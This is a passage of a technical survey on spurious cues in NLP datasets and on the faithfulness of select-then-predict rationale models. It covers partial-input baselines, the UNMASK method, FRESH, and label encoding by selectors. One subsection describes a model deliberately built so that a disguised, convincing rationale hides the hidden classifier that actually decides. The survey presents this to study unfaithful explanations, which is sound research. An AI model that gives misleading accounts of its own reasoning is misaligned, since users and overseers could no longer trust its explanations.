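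When Min and colleagues chose irrelevant paragraphs that fooled their model, its score fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after training on such paragraphs. Harder irrelevant paragraphs therefore helped less than the first drop suggested. Later dataset builders also tested one-paragraph models. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a one-paragraph BERT model scored 8.7 F1 lower on its new dataset than on HotpotQA. But a model that could combine paragraphs also scored lower on the new dataset's answers, so part of the gap may be because the new questions are harder in general.

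In fact-checking, a single passage still seems to settle most claims. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had the language model GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for claims from nine datasets, then dropped the cases with wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the model mostly described matching the claim to a passage that states it directly. One dataset of news summaries was an exception, as about half of its claims needed several pieces of information. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model decided, so this is weaker evidence than a test that withholds text.

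### A cue in the data is not proof of use

These checks concern what a classifier could do with a dataset, but researchers have often concluded that classifiers trained on the full input do rely on the cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and Gururangan and colleagues inferred that such models rely heavily on cues. But the second group may be harder for other reasons, and a model may have used the premise to get examples in the first group right.

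Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the inference directly. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, then rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the new one. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone would give the old answer, which is now wrong.

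RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with all its cues, got about 73% of the 300 edited examples right on average, while a word-counting model got 16%. On another 300 examples from a related task, RoBERTa got about 75%. So it had learned to use the premise, even though a model could reach 70% accuracy on the normal test set from the hypothesis alone.

The paper's title is still too strong. RoBERTa's accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger also attribute a group of confident errors to cues overriding the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, concludes that models trained on full inputs may rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

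### Finding cues automatically and editing them out

To check whether a classifier uses a cue, we have to know which cue to edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues and the edits. Its main test uses BERT and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI.

The search begins when GPT-4o is given 5,000 training examples in small batches, without labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur in the text and, for each one, writes a line of code that returns true or false for any input. For negation, the code tests whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "not". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs it if it doesn't. This produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty code and duplicates left 172.

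Ravuru and Srivastava then ran every pattern on the examples and tested whether it was associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. They required each association to reappear in held-out data with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. They kept the ten best patterns.

Up to this point, the method has found only cues in the data. To see whether a classifier uses them, Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. All ten patterns passed this screening, since both classifiers still predicted the associated label unusually often. GPT-4o then made small edits that remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. For each pair of texts, the effect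 is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

where *y* is the label associated with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with BERT's average change in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
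|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

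BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and each used the same patterns in all three training runs. Both were trained on the same data, so the data alone could not have shown which cues each would use.

Ravuru and Srivastava present the last row as a strong cue that neither model uses, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT's average change was about as large as for negation, but there were only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation, and they estimated a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

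Even when a test clearly shows that a model uses a cue, the result is an average over many inputs. For negation, we estimate from the test statistics that the change in BERT's probability had a standard deviation of about 28 points around an average of −7.9. Removing the negation must therefore have mattered a lot for some inputs and little or not at all for others. Finding out whether BERT used the cue on a particular input requires editing that input.

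The results on other tasks are harder to interpret because the method can flag a legitimate reason as a spurious cue. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, both classifiers used all ten patterns that the search found. Seven concern race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points in the BERT run that Ravuru and Srivastava report. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are real evidence of toxicity.

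On film reviews, words such as "excellent" predicted the label well, but the edits had almost no effect, and none of the 13 patterns tested across two datasets counted as used. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because such words express the sentiment itself. However, BERT may have used the words, and the edits may have had little effect because the edited reviews still contained other praise, just as R2 remains when R1 is deleted. An edited review must contain other praise if its label is to stay the same.

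The edits were fairly reliable. A human reviewer found that, of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit can also change other things about a text, and GPT-4o removed patterns jointly when several occurred together. Each measured effect is therefore an upper limit for the single pattern. The search also misses any cue that a line of code cannot express, such as topic or style.

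Retraining gives some independent support for the NLI findings. The best method that used the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on word overlap and similar shortcuts.

### Newer models

BERT and RoBERTa are old and small by the standards of 2026. Many developers now prompt a large language model without training it on the dataset, so the model has had less opportunity to learn the dataset's cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of 77 to 88 for two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. Their scores fell to between 21 and 29 when they saw only the hypothesis, so they clearly needed the premise. The low scores are weaker evidence that the dataset is free of cues, because only a model trained on its hypotheses would have learned any cues in them. With three equally common labels,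 always answering "neutral" gives an F1 of about 17 when averaged over the labels, so a score below 33 does not mean that a model did worse than chance.

Memory is a bigger concern with these models. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without any evidence, and it gave a verdict on about half of them. Only edited evidence, as in symmetric FEVER, shows whether such a model would follow the document when it contradicts the model's memory.

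Further training can bring the problem back. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) examines the label "not enough information", for which dataset builders have to supply evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. If they use a fixed placeholder text, a classifier can learn to recognise the placeholder. Qiu and colleagues deliberately trained on scientific claims paired with placeholders, then tested on passages that were related to the claim but insufficient. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.79 F1 (out of 1) on this label with prompting alone. After training with placeholders it scored 0.05, although it was perfect on the placeholders themselves. After training on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence, it scored 0.82. A developer who fine-tunes a language model should therefore repeat these checks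 on the fine-tuning data and test the finished model with edited inputs, even if the original model did well.

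## Building a classifier that answers from one selected sentence

Classifier B in the Crawford table relies on R2 but displays R1. A developer can rule out this kind of unfaithful rationale by giving the answering component only the claim and the displayed sentence. That component can still answer from the claim's wording, as classifier C does, because it has to read the claim.

### Three designs and what they guarantee

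DeYoung and colleagues built a pipeline of two models for ERASER. The first scores each sentence separately for how likely it is to be annotated evidence. The second receives the highest-scoring sentence and predicts the label. In the stronger version, both are BERT models. They share no weights, and the second is trained on sentences that annotators marked, not on the first model's choices. The pipeline therefore needs annotated rationales, and it displays the sentence that most resembles what annotators mark, which may not be the one that would most help the second model predict the label.

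FRESH, a method from Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, works without annotated rationales:

1. Train a support model on the full text and compute an importance score for every word, for example from its attention weights.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new predictor on the extracted text alone.

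The importance scores don't have to explain the support model correctly, because FRESH discards that model's answer. On Movies, the best versions had an F1 of 0.94 when given 30% of each review, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full review. On MultiRC, the best version had an F1 of 0.67 when given 20% of the passage, compared with 0.68 for a model given all of it.

Glockner and colleagues use a single network to select a sentence and classify the claim. It reads the claim with each sentence separately and answers from the highest-scoring pair.

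| | ERASER pipeline | FRESH | Glockner's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the selection | a separate model that imitates annotators | importance scores from a model that read the whole text | the network that also answers |
| Needs annotated rationales | yes | no | no |
| What the answer is based on | the claim or question and one sentence | the claim or question, if any, and the extracted words | the claim or question and one sentence |

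Like any select-then-predict classifier, these designs guarantee only that no text outside the selection reached the predictor. *Learn from A Rationalist*, a 2026 paper that trains small select-then-predict models to imitate larger ones, overstates this by saying the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones used. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected a passage or how the predictor used it. FRESH's selection also comes from a model that has read the whole text, so the choice of words may itself carry information about the label.

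Because Glockner's design scores each sentence separately, deleting any unselected sentence changes neither the selection nor the answer. Keeping only the selected sentence leaves the predicted probability the same, so the sufficiency score is exactly zero. But deleting the selected sentence may also leave the answer unchanged, because the model then selects the sentence with the next-highest score. If the model answers from R1 and we delete R1, R2 can still produce "supports". A low comprehensiveness score would then reflect the second piece of evidence and would not show that R1 was an unfaithful rationale.

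### How the one-sentence model learns what to select

For a claim *q* and a document with *n* sentences, Glockner and colleagues create *n* + 1 inputs:

$$(q, \varnothing),\ (q, s_1),\ (q, s_2),\ \ldots,\ (q, s_n)$$

The first input is the claim alone, which they include because some claims can be labelled without the document. BERT processes every input with the same weights and gives each label *y* a raw score, or logit, $z_{i,y}$. The model's confidence in input *i* is its largest logit, and its loss on that input is the usual cross-entropy for the correct label $y^*$:

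$$c_i = \max_y z_{i,y} \qquad\qquad l_i = -\log \frac{e^{z_{i,y^*}}}{\sum_y e^{z_{i,y}}}$$

Most sentences in a document say nothing about the claim, so a plain average of the losses would penalise the model for failing to find the label where there is no evidence for it. The losses therefore need weights. Raw confidences would not work as weights, because the model could push the total towards minus infinity by giving every input a hugely negative confidence. Glockner and colleagues use a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one:

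$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}} \qquad\qquad L = \sum_i w_i\, l_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the most confident inputs. Since the weights sum to one, the model cannot ignore every input. It keeps *L* low by assigning high confidence to inputs from which it can predict the correct label. At test time, it answers from the input with the highest confidence.

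Differentiating *L* with respect to one confidence, through the weights only, shows how the selection develops:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \frac{w_i\,(l_i - L)}{\tau}$$

This part of the training raises the confidence of every input whose loss is below the weighted average *L*, and lowers the others.

Suppose the Crawford document has only three sentences: R1, R2 and one about her withdrawal from public life. The logits below are invented, the correct label is "supports", and $\tau = 1$.

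| Input | Logit, supports | Logit, refutes | Confidence | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.046 |
| claim + withdrawal from public life | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.854 | 0.051 |
| claim + R1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 | 0.562 |
| claim + R2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.049 | 0.341 |

The model selects R1 and answers "supports". The weighted loss is 0.096, while a plain average would be 0.369, mostly because of the two inputs without evidence. With $\tau = 0.5$, the weight on R1 would rise to 0.72. The losses for R1 and R2 are both below 0.096, so training raises the model's confidence in both. The objective does little to favor one good sentence over another.

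The objective also does little to discourage the model from relying on a spurious cue. Suppose a claim contains "did not" and its correct label is "refutes". The logit for "refutes" is 3.0 for the claim alone, 3.1 with an irrelevant sentence and 2.9 with the real evidence, while the logit for "supports" is always −1. The loss is about 0.02 in all three cases, so training does little to change these logits. The model displays the irrelevant sentence because adding it raises the logit for "refutes" by 0.1.

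Rationale supervision adds a second loss, which treats each confidence as a prediction of whether annotators marked the sentence. For marked sentences, it uses the logit of the correct label instead of the largest one, so that high confidence in a wrong label doesn't reduce the loss. The loss can penalise good evidence when the annotation is incomplete, as it is in FEVER. If annotators had marked only R1, R2 would add 2.58 to this loss, more than the other three inputs combined, and training would push hardest to lower the confidence of R2, even though it is good evidence.

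### Right labels without the annotated evidence

On FEVER, Glockner and colleagues count the evidence as right if the selection includes every sentence of at least one annotated set.

| Model | Trained with annotated rationales? | Label right | Label and evidence both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | no | 90.2% | does not select |
| ERASER pipeline | yes | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Glockner's model | no | 90.1% | 72.2% |
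| Glockner's model | yes | 90.7% | 83.9% |

Answering from one sentence barely reduced accuracy. But without rationale supervision, the model gave the right label without selecting a complete annotated set for 17.9% of claims, compared with 6.8% with supervision. In the unsupervised cases, the selected sentence rarely belonged to an annotated set, since counting any overlap instead of requiring a complete set raises the 72.2% only to 73.2%. The 72.2% is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three training runs.

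The 17.9% combines at least three kinds of correct answer, so it is not simply the rate of right answers for wrong reasons. The model may have found valid evidence that no annotator marked. It may have answered from the claim's wording and displayed whichever sentence scored highest. Or it may have selected a related but inadequate sentence and relied on shared words or on facts learned in pretraining. The 72.2% may also include right answers for wrong reasons, because a model that answers from the claim can still select the annotated sentence.

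Glockner and colleagues did not separate these cases. A developer could do so on a random sample of right answers, including those with annotated evidence:

1. Show people the claim and the selected sentence, with any pronouns explained, and ask for a label or "cannot tell".
2. If they reach the correct label, edit the sentence so that it contradicts that label. If they cannot tell, replace it with an unrelated sentence.
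3. Run the model on the claim and the new sentence alone. In the full document, another sentence could take over and hide the effect.

| Is the sentence enough for people? | Does the model's answer change? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model used valid evidence, whether or not annotators had marked it |
| yes | no | the model used the claim's wording or its memory, and the good sentence hides this |
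| no | yes | the model used something in the sentence that is not adequate evidence, such as shared words |
| no | no | the model used the claim's wording or its memory |

Running the model on the claim alone is a first check that takes less compute. If the model predicts the same label with nearly the same confidence as it does with the sentence, it probably didn't need the sentence.

These logits would also help explain another finding. When Glockner and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale, the model trained with rationales gave most unselected sentences scores near the minimum, while the model trained without them gave a noticeable number scores near the maximum. They suspect that the selected sentence was not essential to the answer in such cases. The document may instead have had a second good sentence, like R2. If so, the claim alone should score low. If the model was using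 a cue in the claim's wording, the claim alone should score about as high as the sentences.

Glockner and colleagues report that the unsupervised model rarely selected the claim alone, and they take this as a sign that the sentences helped at least partly. This is weak evidence because every other input also contains the claim. An average document has 12 sentences, so a model that ignored them would give all 13 inputs nearly the same score and might select the claim alone only about one time in 13.

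Symmetric FEVER is a better test because its new pairs break the link between a claim's wording and its label. On the 717 new pairs, the unsupervised model had an F1 of 65.1, about the same as full-text BERT's 64.5. Random guessing would score about 50, so both models were using the evidence to some extent. But restricting the answer to one sentence did little to reduce reliance on the claim. The version trained with rationales scored 67.8, but its standard deviation of 3.7 is larger than its 2.7-point advantage over the unsupervised model.

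### When the reason is missing evidence

Glockner and colleagues report that a model answering from one sentence reached 66.8% accuracy on MultiRC without rationale supervision and 69.1% with it, even though every item is supposed to need at least two sentences. BERT reached 67.7% with the full text, and always giving the more common label would score 57.2%. The unsupervised figure averages three training runs, including one that went badly wrong, in which the model never selected an annotated sentence and scored 61.3%. The other two runs scored 69.0% and 69.9%.

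Part of the explanation is that a model can answer "False" without finding any evidence against the proposed answer. The best unsupervised model had selected an annotated sentence in 79.4% of the cases where it correctly answered "True", but in only 36.2% of those where it correctly answered "False". Glockner and colleagues also deleted all the annotated evidence from the validation passages and ran a full-text BERT on what was left. It answered "False" to most items of both kinds, so it correctly labelled 81.8% of the False answers but only 28.4% of the True ones.

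Whether this is a mistake depends on what the missing evidence can show. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a useful condition. Finding no support for something justifies a negative answer only if the evidence is complete and covers everything the question asks about:

$$S(q) \subseteq S(E)$$

Here *S(q)* is the scope of the question and *S(E)* is the scope that the evidence covers completely. A full index of a conference's papers can show that no title contains a certain phrase, but the top 20 search results cannot. In their tests, models from three language-model families often answered "no" from incomplete evidence.

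If a MultiRC question asks only what the passage supports, the whole passage can justify the answer "False" when nothing in it supports the proposed answer, but no single sentence can show this. Glockner's model answers "False" only if none of its inputs produces a higher logit for "True", so the decision depends on every sentence. The model displays the highest-scoring sentence, which is only part of the reason for its answer. It would be more accurate to tell the user that the model found no supporting sentence.

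A classifier should not support or refute a FEVER claim without evidence, but ERASER's version of the dataset has no "not enough information" label, so the classifier has to answer "supports" or "refutes" anyway. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) deleted the annotated evidence and measured how much RoBERTa's probability for its original answer dropped. On FEVER, it dropped more for "refutes" than for "supports". The drops evened out when they divided each one by the drop from deleting the entire input, which suggests that the model leaned towards "supports" when the input was empty.

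On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues found that the annotated evidence mattered more for False answers than for True ones. This seems to conflict with Glockner's deletion test, although the two used different models and measures. The label a classifier defaults to without evidence may therefore vary between models, so a developer should measure it by running the classifier on an empty document. Glockner and colleagues recommend adding unanswerable examples to future datasets so that missing evidence does not automatically mean "False".

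Word overlap explains much of the remaining performance on MultiRC. In one example, the question is where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, and the proposed answer is "in the water". The unsupervised model selected "They changed into their bathing suits and went to the water" and wrongly answered "True", while the supervised model selected a sentence about them falling asleep and correctly answered "False".

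To find out how far such overlap could go, Glockner and colleagues built a classifier that uses only two numbers. It picks the sentence with the highest value of

$$r = 0.4\, q_s + 1.0\, a_s$$

where $q_s$ and $a_s$ are the numbers of words that the sentence shares with the question and the proposed answer. It then predicts the label from those two counts. Its F1 was 58.1 on the test data, compared with 67.3 for full-text BERT. Random guessing would score about 50, so two word counts account for roughly half of BERT's advantage over chance.

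Full-text BERT also seemed to depend on the same features as the one-sentence models. Glockner and colleagues grouped the test items by how many of three unsupervised one-sentence models answered correctly. BERT's F1 was 93.3 on the 2,314 items that all three got right and 11.8 on the 641 that all three got wrong. Some of this gap would appear with any similar models, because hard or mislabelled items would fall in the second group. But 11.8 is far below chance, so BERT was mostly giving the same wrong answers as models that could not combine sentences. If it had often combined sentences successfully, it should have done better on these items.

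### Why the method fails on film reviews

On the Movies dataset, Glockner's unsupervised model got 60.6% of the labels right, compared with 90.1% for full-text BERT and 50% for guessing. It recognised 93% of the negative reviews in the development data but only 32% of the positive ones.

The trouble arises because most reviews mix praise and complaint. Glockner and colleagues cite a negative review in which four sentences praise the actors and a subplot before the next one says that "the film ultimately fails". During training, each sentence of praise produces a high loss because the correct label is "negative". The model can reduce this loss by learning to classify praise as negative or by lowering its confidence on sentences of praise. Both make positive reviews harder to recognise. In one positive review, the model selected a favourable sentence but still answered "negative".

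Another problem is that the model takes the label with the single highest logit without weighing the praise against the complaints, so one strongly worded sentence can decide a long review. In another positive review, it selected the closing remark "so really it's scary" and answered "negative".

Rationale supervision raised accuracy to 85.8%, since the annotations mark which sentences reflect the overall verdict. FRESH's results with 30% of each review suggest that selecting more text also helps. The one-sentence design therefore suits tasks where all the evidence in a document supports the same label. A fact-checker that reads conflicting sources would have the same problem as the review classifier.

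### Words and context within the selected sentence

Even when the model did use the selected sentence, we have no guarantee about which words it used. It might answer "supports" from R1 because R1 contains "Crawford" and "married", without using "four". We could test this by changing the number in R1 to two and running the model on only the claim and the edited sentence.

The model also scores each sentence without its context. R2 begins with "Her first three marriages", but the model does not receive the sentences that identify whose marriages these were. If R2 were about another actress in the same document, the model would receive the same input and give the same answer. Glockner and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this weakness, especially in versions that combine separate sentences, and they recommend always showing users the selected sentence in context. A reader can then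 notice if the sentence is about someone else, but should know that the model did not receive the surrounding text.

### What annotated rationales change

Rationale supervision can improve the displayed evidence much more than the answers. On MultiRC, it raised the share of correct False answers displayed with an annotated sentence from 36.2% to 80.3% in the best one-sentence models. Average accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, less than the variation between the unsupervised runs.

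Glockner and colleagues found more direct evidence in models that could select up to two sentences. Without supervision, the model chose a single sentence for 99.0% of MultiRC items, while the supervised model chose two for 51.4%. They then looked at items where the two models agreed on the label and the supervised one had added a sentence to the unsupervised one's choice. They ran the supervised model on each of its two sentences separately:

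| Input | "True" answers that stayed the same | "False" answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| only the sentence both models chose | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| only the added sentence | 51.3% | 99.5% |

For "True", the added sentence was hardly ever necessary, so the two-sentence rationale included more than the answer depended on. Supervision had trained the model to show more of what annotators marked. For "False", the added sentence was almost always enough, so it may have influenced the decision.

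Annotated rationales can also improve the answers, particularly when the unsupervised selector is weak. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained a select-then-predict model whose selector reads the whole text and keeps a set share of the sentences. The table shows F1 scores for the labels.

| Training and input | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
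|---|---|---|---|
| selected sentences, no annotated rationales | 84.7 | 62.1 | 84.0 |
| selected sentences, rationales for 25% of training examples | 88.8 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| full text | 89.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 |
| only the annotated evidence, in training and testing | 91.8 | 76.6 | 97.0 |

Using a quarter of the annotations almost closed the gap to the full-text model on FEVER and MultiRC. Glockner's unsupervised model was already close to full-text BERT on these datasets, so it had less to gain. In Jain and colleagues' experiments with FRESH, annotated rationales helped slightly on clinical trial reports but not on MultiRC. Models can also be trained for properties of the explanation itself. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) does this for faithfulness and for similar explanations on similar inputs, among other properties, and reports better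 answers and better agreement with annotators on three tasks.

However, better selection on ordinary documents may not carry over to altered ones. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Paranjape's model on FEVER documents to which they had added a distractor, a sentence that resembles the claim but doesn't affect its label. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

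When the distractor was at the start of the document, the model trained with rationales selected it 88% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained without them. The model trained with rationales also selected the annotated evidence more often, 88% of the time compared with 66%. It may have learned to look for sentences that resemble the claim, which would make it more likely to select either the distractor or the evidence. Averaged over distractors at the start and end, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 81.4%, while the other model's fell from 87.8% to 82.6%.

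Chen and colleagues reduced the supervised model's loss from 8.8 points to 3.9 by adding random Wikipedia sentences to the training documents and penalising the model for selecting them.

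## Checking whether the selector has already made the decision

In most select-then-predict classifiers, unlike Glockner's one-sentence model, the selector processes the whole text before it selects any words. It can therefore infer the label itself and then select words that lead the predictor to the same label.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two forms of this failure. The selector can signal the label through its pattern of selection, regardless of what the selected words mean. It can also decide the label from one passage and then hand over a different passage that will produce the same answer.

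### A label encoded in the pattern of selection

A selector could show only the first word of a negative review and only the last word of a positive one. The predictor could then get every label right by checking which end the word came from. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use this example to explain what they call degeneration, where the rationale encodes the label in trivial features such as position or punctuation. Such a rationale would do very well under Lei's training objective because it is only one word long and still lets the predictor get the label right.

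Penalising length encourages such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that when an input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature, because its position is enough to identify the label. They also found this in a trained model, L2X, which selects features and then predicts from them. L2X had to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the selector must have recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. A selector that picks one of 12 sentences has more than enough positions to signal "supports" or "refutes".

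Jacovi and Goldberg tested text classifiers for such codes by training a separate neural network to predict each classifier's answer from its mask alone. The mask is the string of ones and zeros that records which words the classifier kept. They tested Lei's model, a 2019 variant by Bastings, Aziz and Titov that uses a different training method, and FRESH. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent.

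| Dataset | Chance | Lei's model | Bastings's variant | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | no result | 54.2 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (trial reports) | 33.3 | 33.5 | no result | 38.9 |

The masks usually carried some information about the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictors used it. A mask can also reveal the answer when the selector has only picked out relevant evidence. If critics tend to put their complaints at the end of a review, such a selector will choose later words in negative reviews. The mask is also as long as the text, and length may predict the label. Finally, the chance figures assume that every answer is equally common, so a classifier that favours one label would be easier to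 predict than those figures suggest.

A low score is not conclusive either, because the selector can encode the label in the words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of selecting commas for one label and full stops for another. To test for this kind of code, they counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and total words in each rationale, then used the counts to predict the classifier's answer. On IMDB, the counts predicted the answers of Lei's model with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the same counts taken from the full reviews. On AG News, the figures were 46.8% and 41.4%. Selection therefore made these superficial features slightly more informative, but the test covers only a few of the possible codes.

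### A decision from one passage and a rationale from another

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the other failure with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier wrongly calls it negative and displays "disappointed". The mistake looks innocent, but the selector could have decided the label from "Iran" and then selected "disappointed" to display. This could happen if "Iran" predicts a negative label in the training data more strongly than "disappointed" does, since favourable reviews often contain "not disappointed", and if the selector has learned to imitate human annotators, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason.

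This selector shows the predictor "disappointed" only when it has already classified the review as "negative", so the predictor learns from its training data that the word is a reliable sign of a negative review. If we replace "Iran" with "Hawaii", the answer changes to "positive", although "disappointed" is still in the text.

A selector that has read the whole Crawford document can also reach "supports" from R2 but pass along R1. This recreates classifier B, which the design was meant to rule out.

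Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a small example that we can work through exactly. The input consists of three fair coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*, each recorded as 0 or 1. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* is 0, the label equals *b* with probability 0.9. The selector looks at *c*, then shows *a* in the first case and *b* in the second. It never shows *c*. Suppose that *a* is 1:

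| What we know | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|
| *a* is 1 | 0.7 |
| *a* is 1, and the selector chose to show *a* | 0.9 |

The 0.7 is the average of 0.9, for when *c* is 1, and 0.5, for when *c* is 0 and *a* is irrelevant. The selector's choice raises it to 0.9 because it reveals *c*. Puli and colleagues turn this into a definition. A selection encodes the label if, once we know the selected values, the fact that the selector chose them still tells us something about the label. In symbols, selection *v* with values *a* is encoding if

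$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

where $E_v$ is 1 when the selector chose *v* and 0 otherwise. The definition covers the first-word code as well as the review about Iran.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build a model that fails in this way on purpose:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole reviews.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier, then shows the first word of the review if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
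3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from the selected words.

The finished model should be as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but its rationale explains nothing. Zheng and colleagues then disguise this by changing the selector. It still runs the classifier first, but now shows the three most positive words after a positive answer and the three most negative words after a negative one, which a user would find convincing. Finally, a single neural network could learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together, and the result would look like any other select-then-predict model.

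### Can people understand how the selector chooses?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a decision only if we also understand how the selector chose that rationale. To find out whether anyone understands this, they trained Lei's model and Bastings's variant on film-review sentences with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They then replaced single words with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They used BERT to generate 30 words that would fit the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to keep only those with a similar meaning. People who checked 100 of the replacements judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the same rationale was still adequate for all 91.

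Zheng and colleagues kept only the replacements that left the model's answer unchanged. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings's variant and 22.6% for Lei's model. The changes in selection were at the replaced word itself 78.3% of the time in Lei's model but only 29.6% of the time in Bastings's variant, where the others were often five or more words away.

These figures don't show that either selector had already made the decision. If a sentence contains two equally good words, a selector that hasn't made the decision may still switch between them after any small change, just as it might switch between R1 and R2. Most of the changed rationales also differed by only one word. In Bastings's variant, a word can be partly selected, and Zheng and colleagues counted any weight above zero as a selection, so some of the changes may have been very small. The test does show that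 the selection depends on things a reader would not expect to matter.

In a separate test, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of how a model's rationale had or hadn't changed after a replacement. They then had to tell real pairs of rationales from mismatched ones. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. With so few answers, the true rate could be from about 45% to 67%, so the students may have understood the selector a little, but they did not understand it well enough to notice a hidden decision.

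### How selection can create a correlation in clean data

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that removing spurious cues from the dataset is not enough to prevent this, because the selector can create a new cue from a feature unrelated to the label. They show a beer review for which Lei's model selected only a full stop and predicted "positive", though they acknowledge that they picked the example for effect.

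Suppose we have 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every review contains both a full stop and a comma. Neither mark says anything about the label. The selector shows one mark from each review, and these are invented counts:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a full stop | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| selector shows the full stop | 450 | 50 | 90% |
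| selector shows the comma | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The label *Y* is independent of the full stop *T* in the data, but not in what the predictor receives from selector *g*:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid T) = P(Y{=}1) = 0.5 \qquad\qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}T,\, g) = 0.9$$

Here *Z* is the selected text. Independence in the whole dataset does not guarantee independence after selection, because the selector's choice can depend on the rest of the review. Liu and colleagues say that earlier work overlooked this by treating the selected texts as an ordinary sample of the data.

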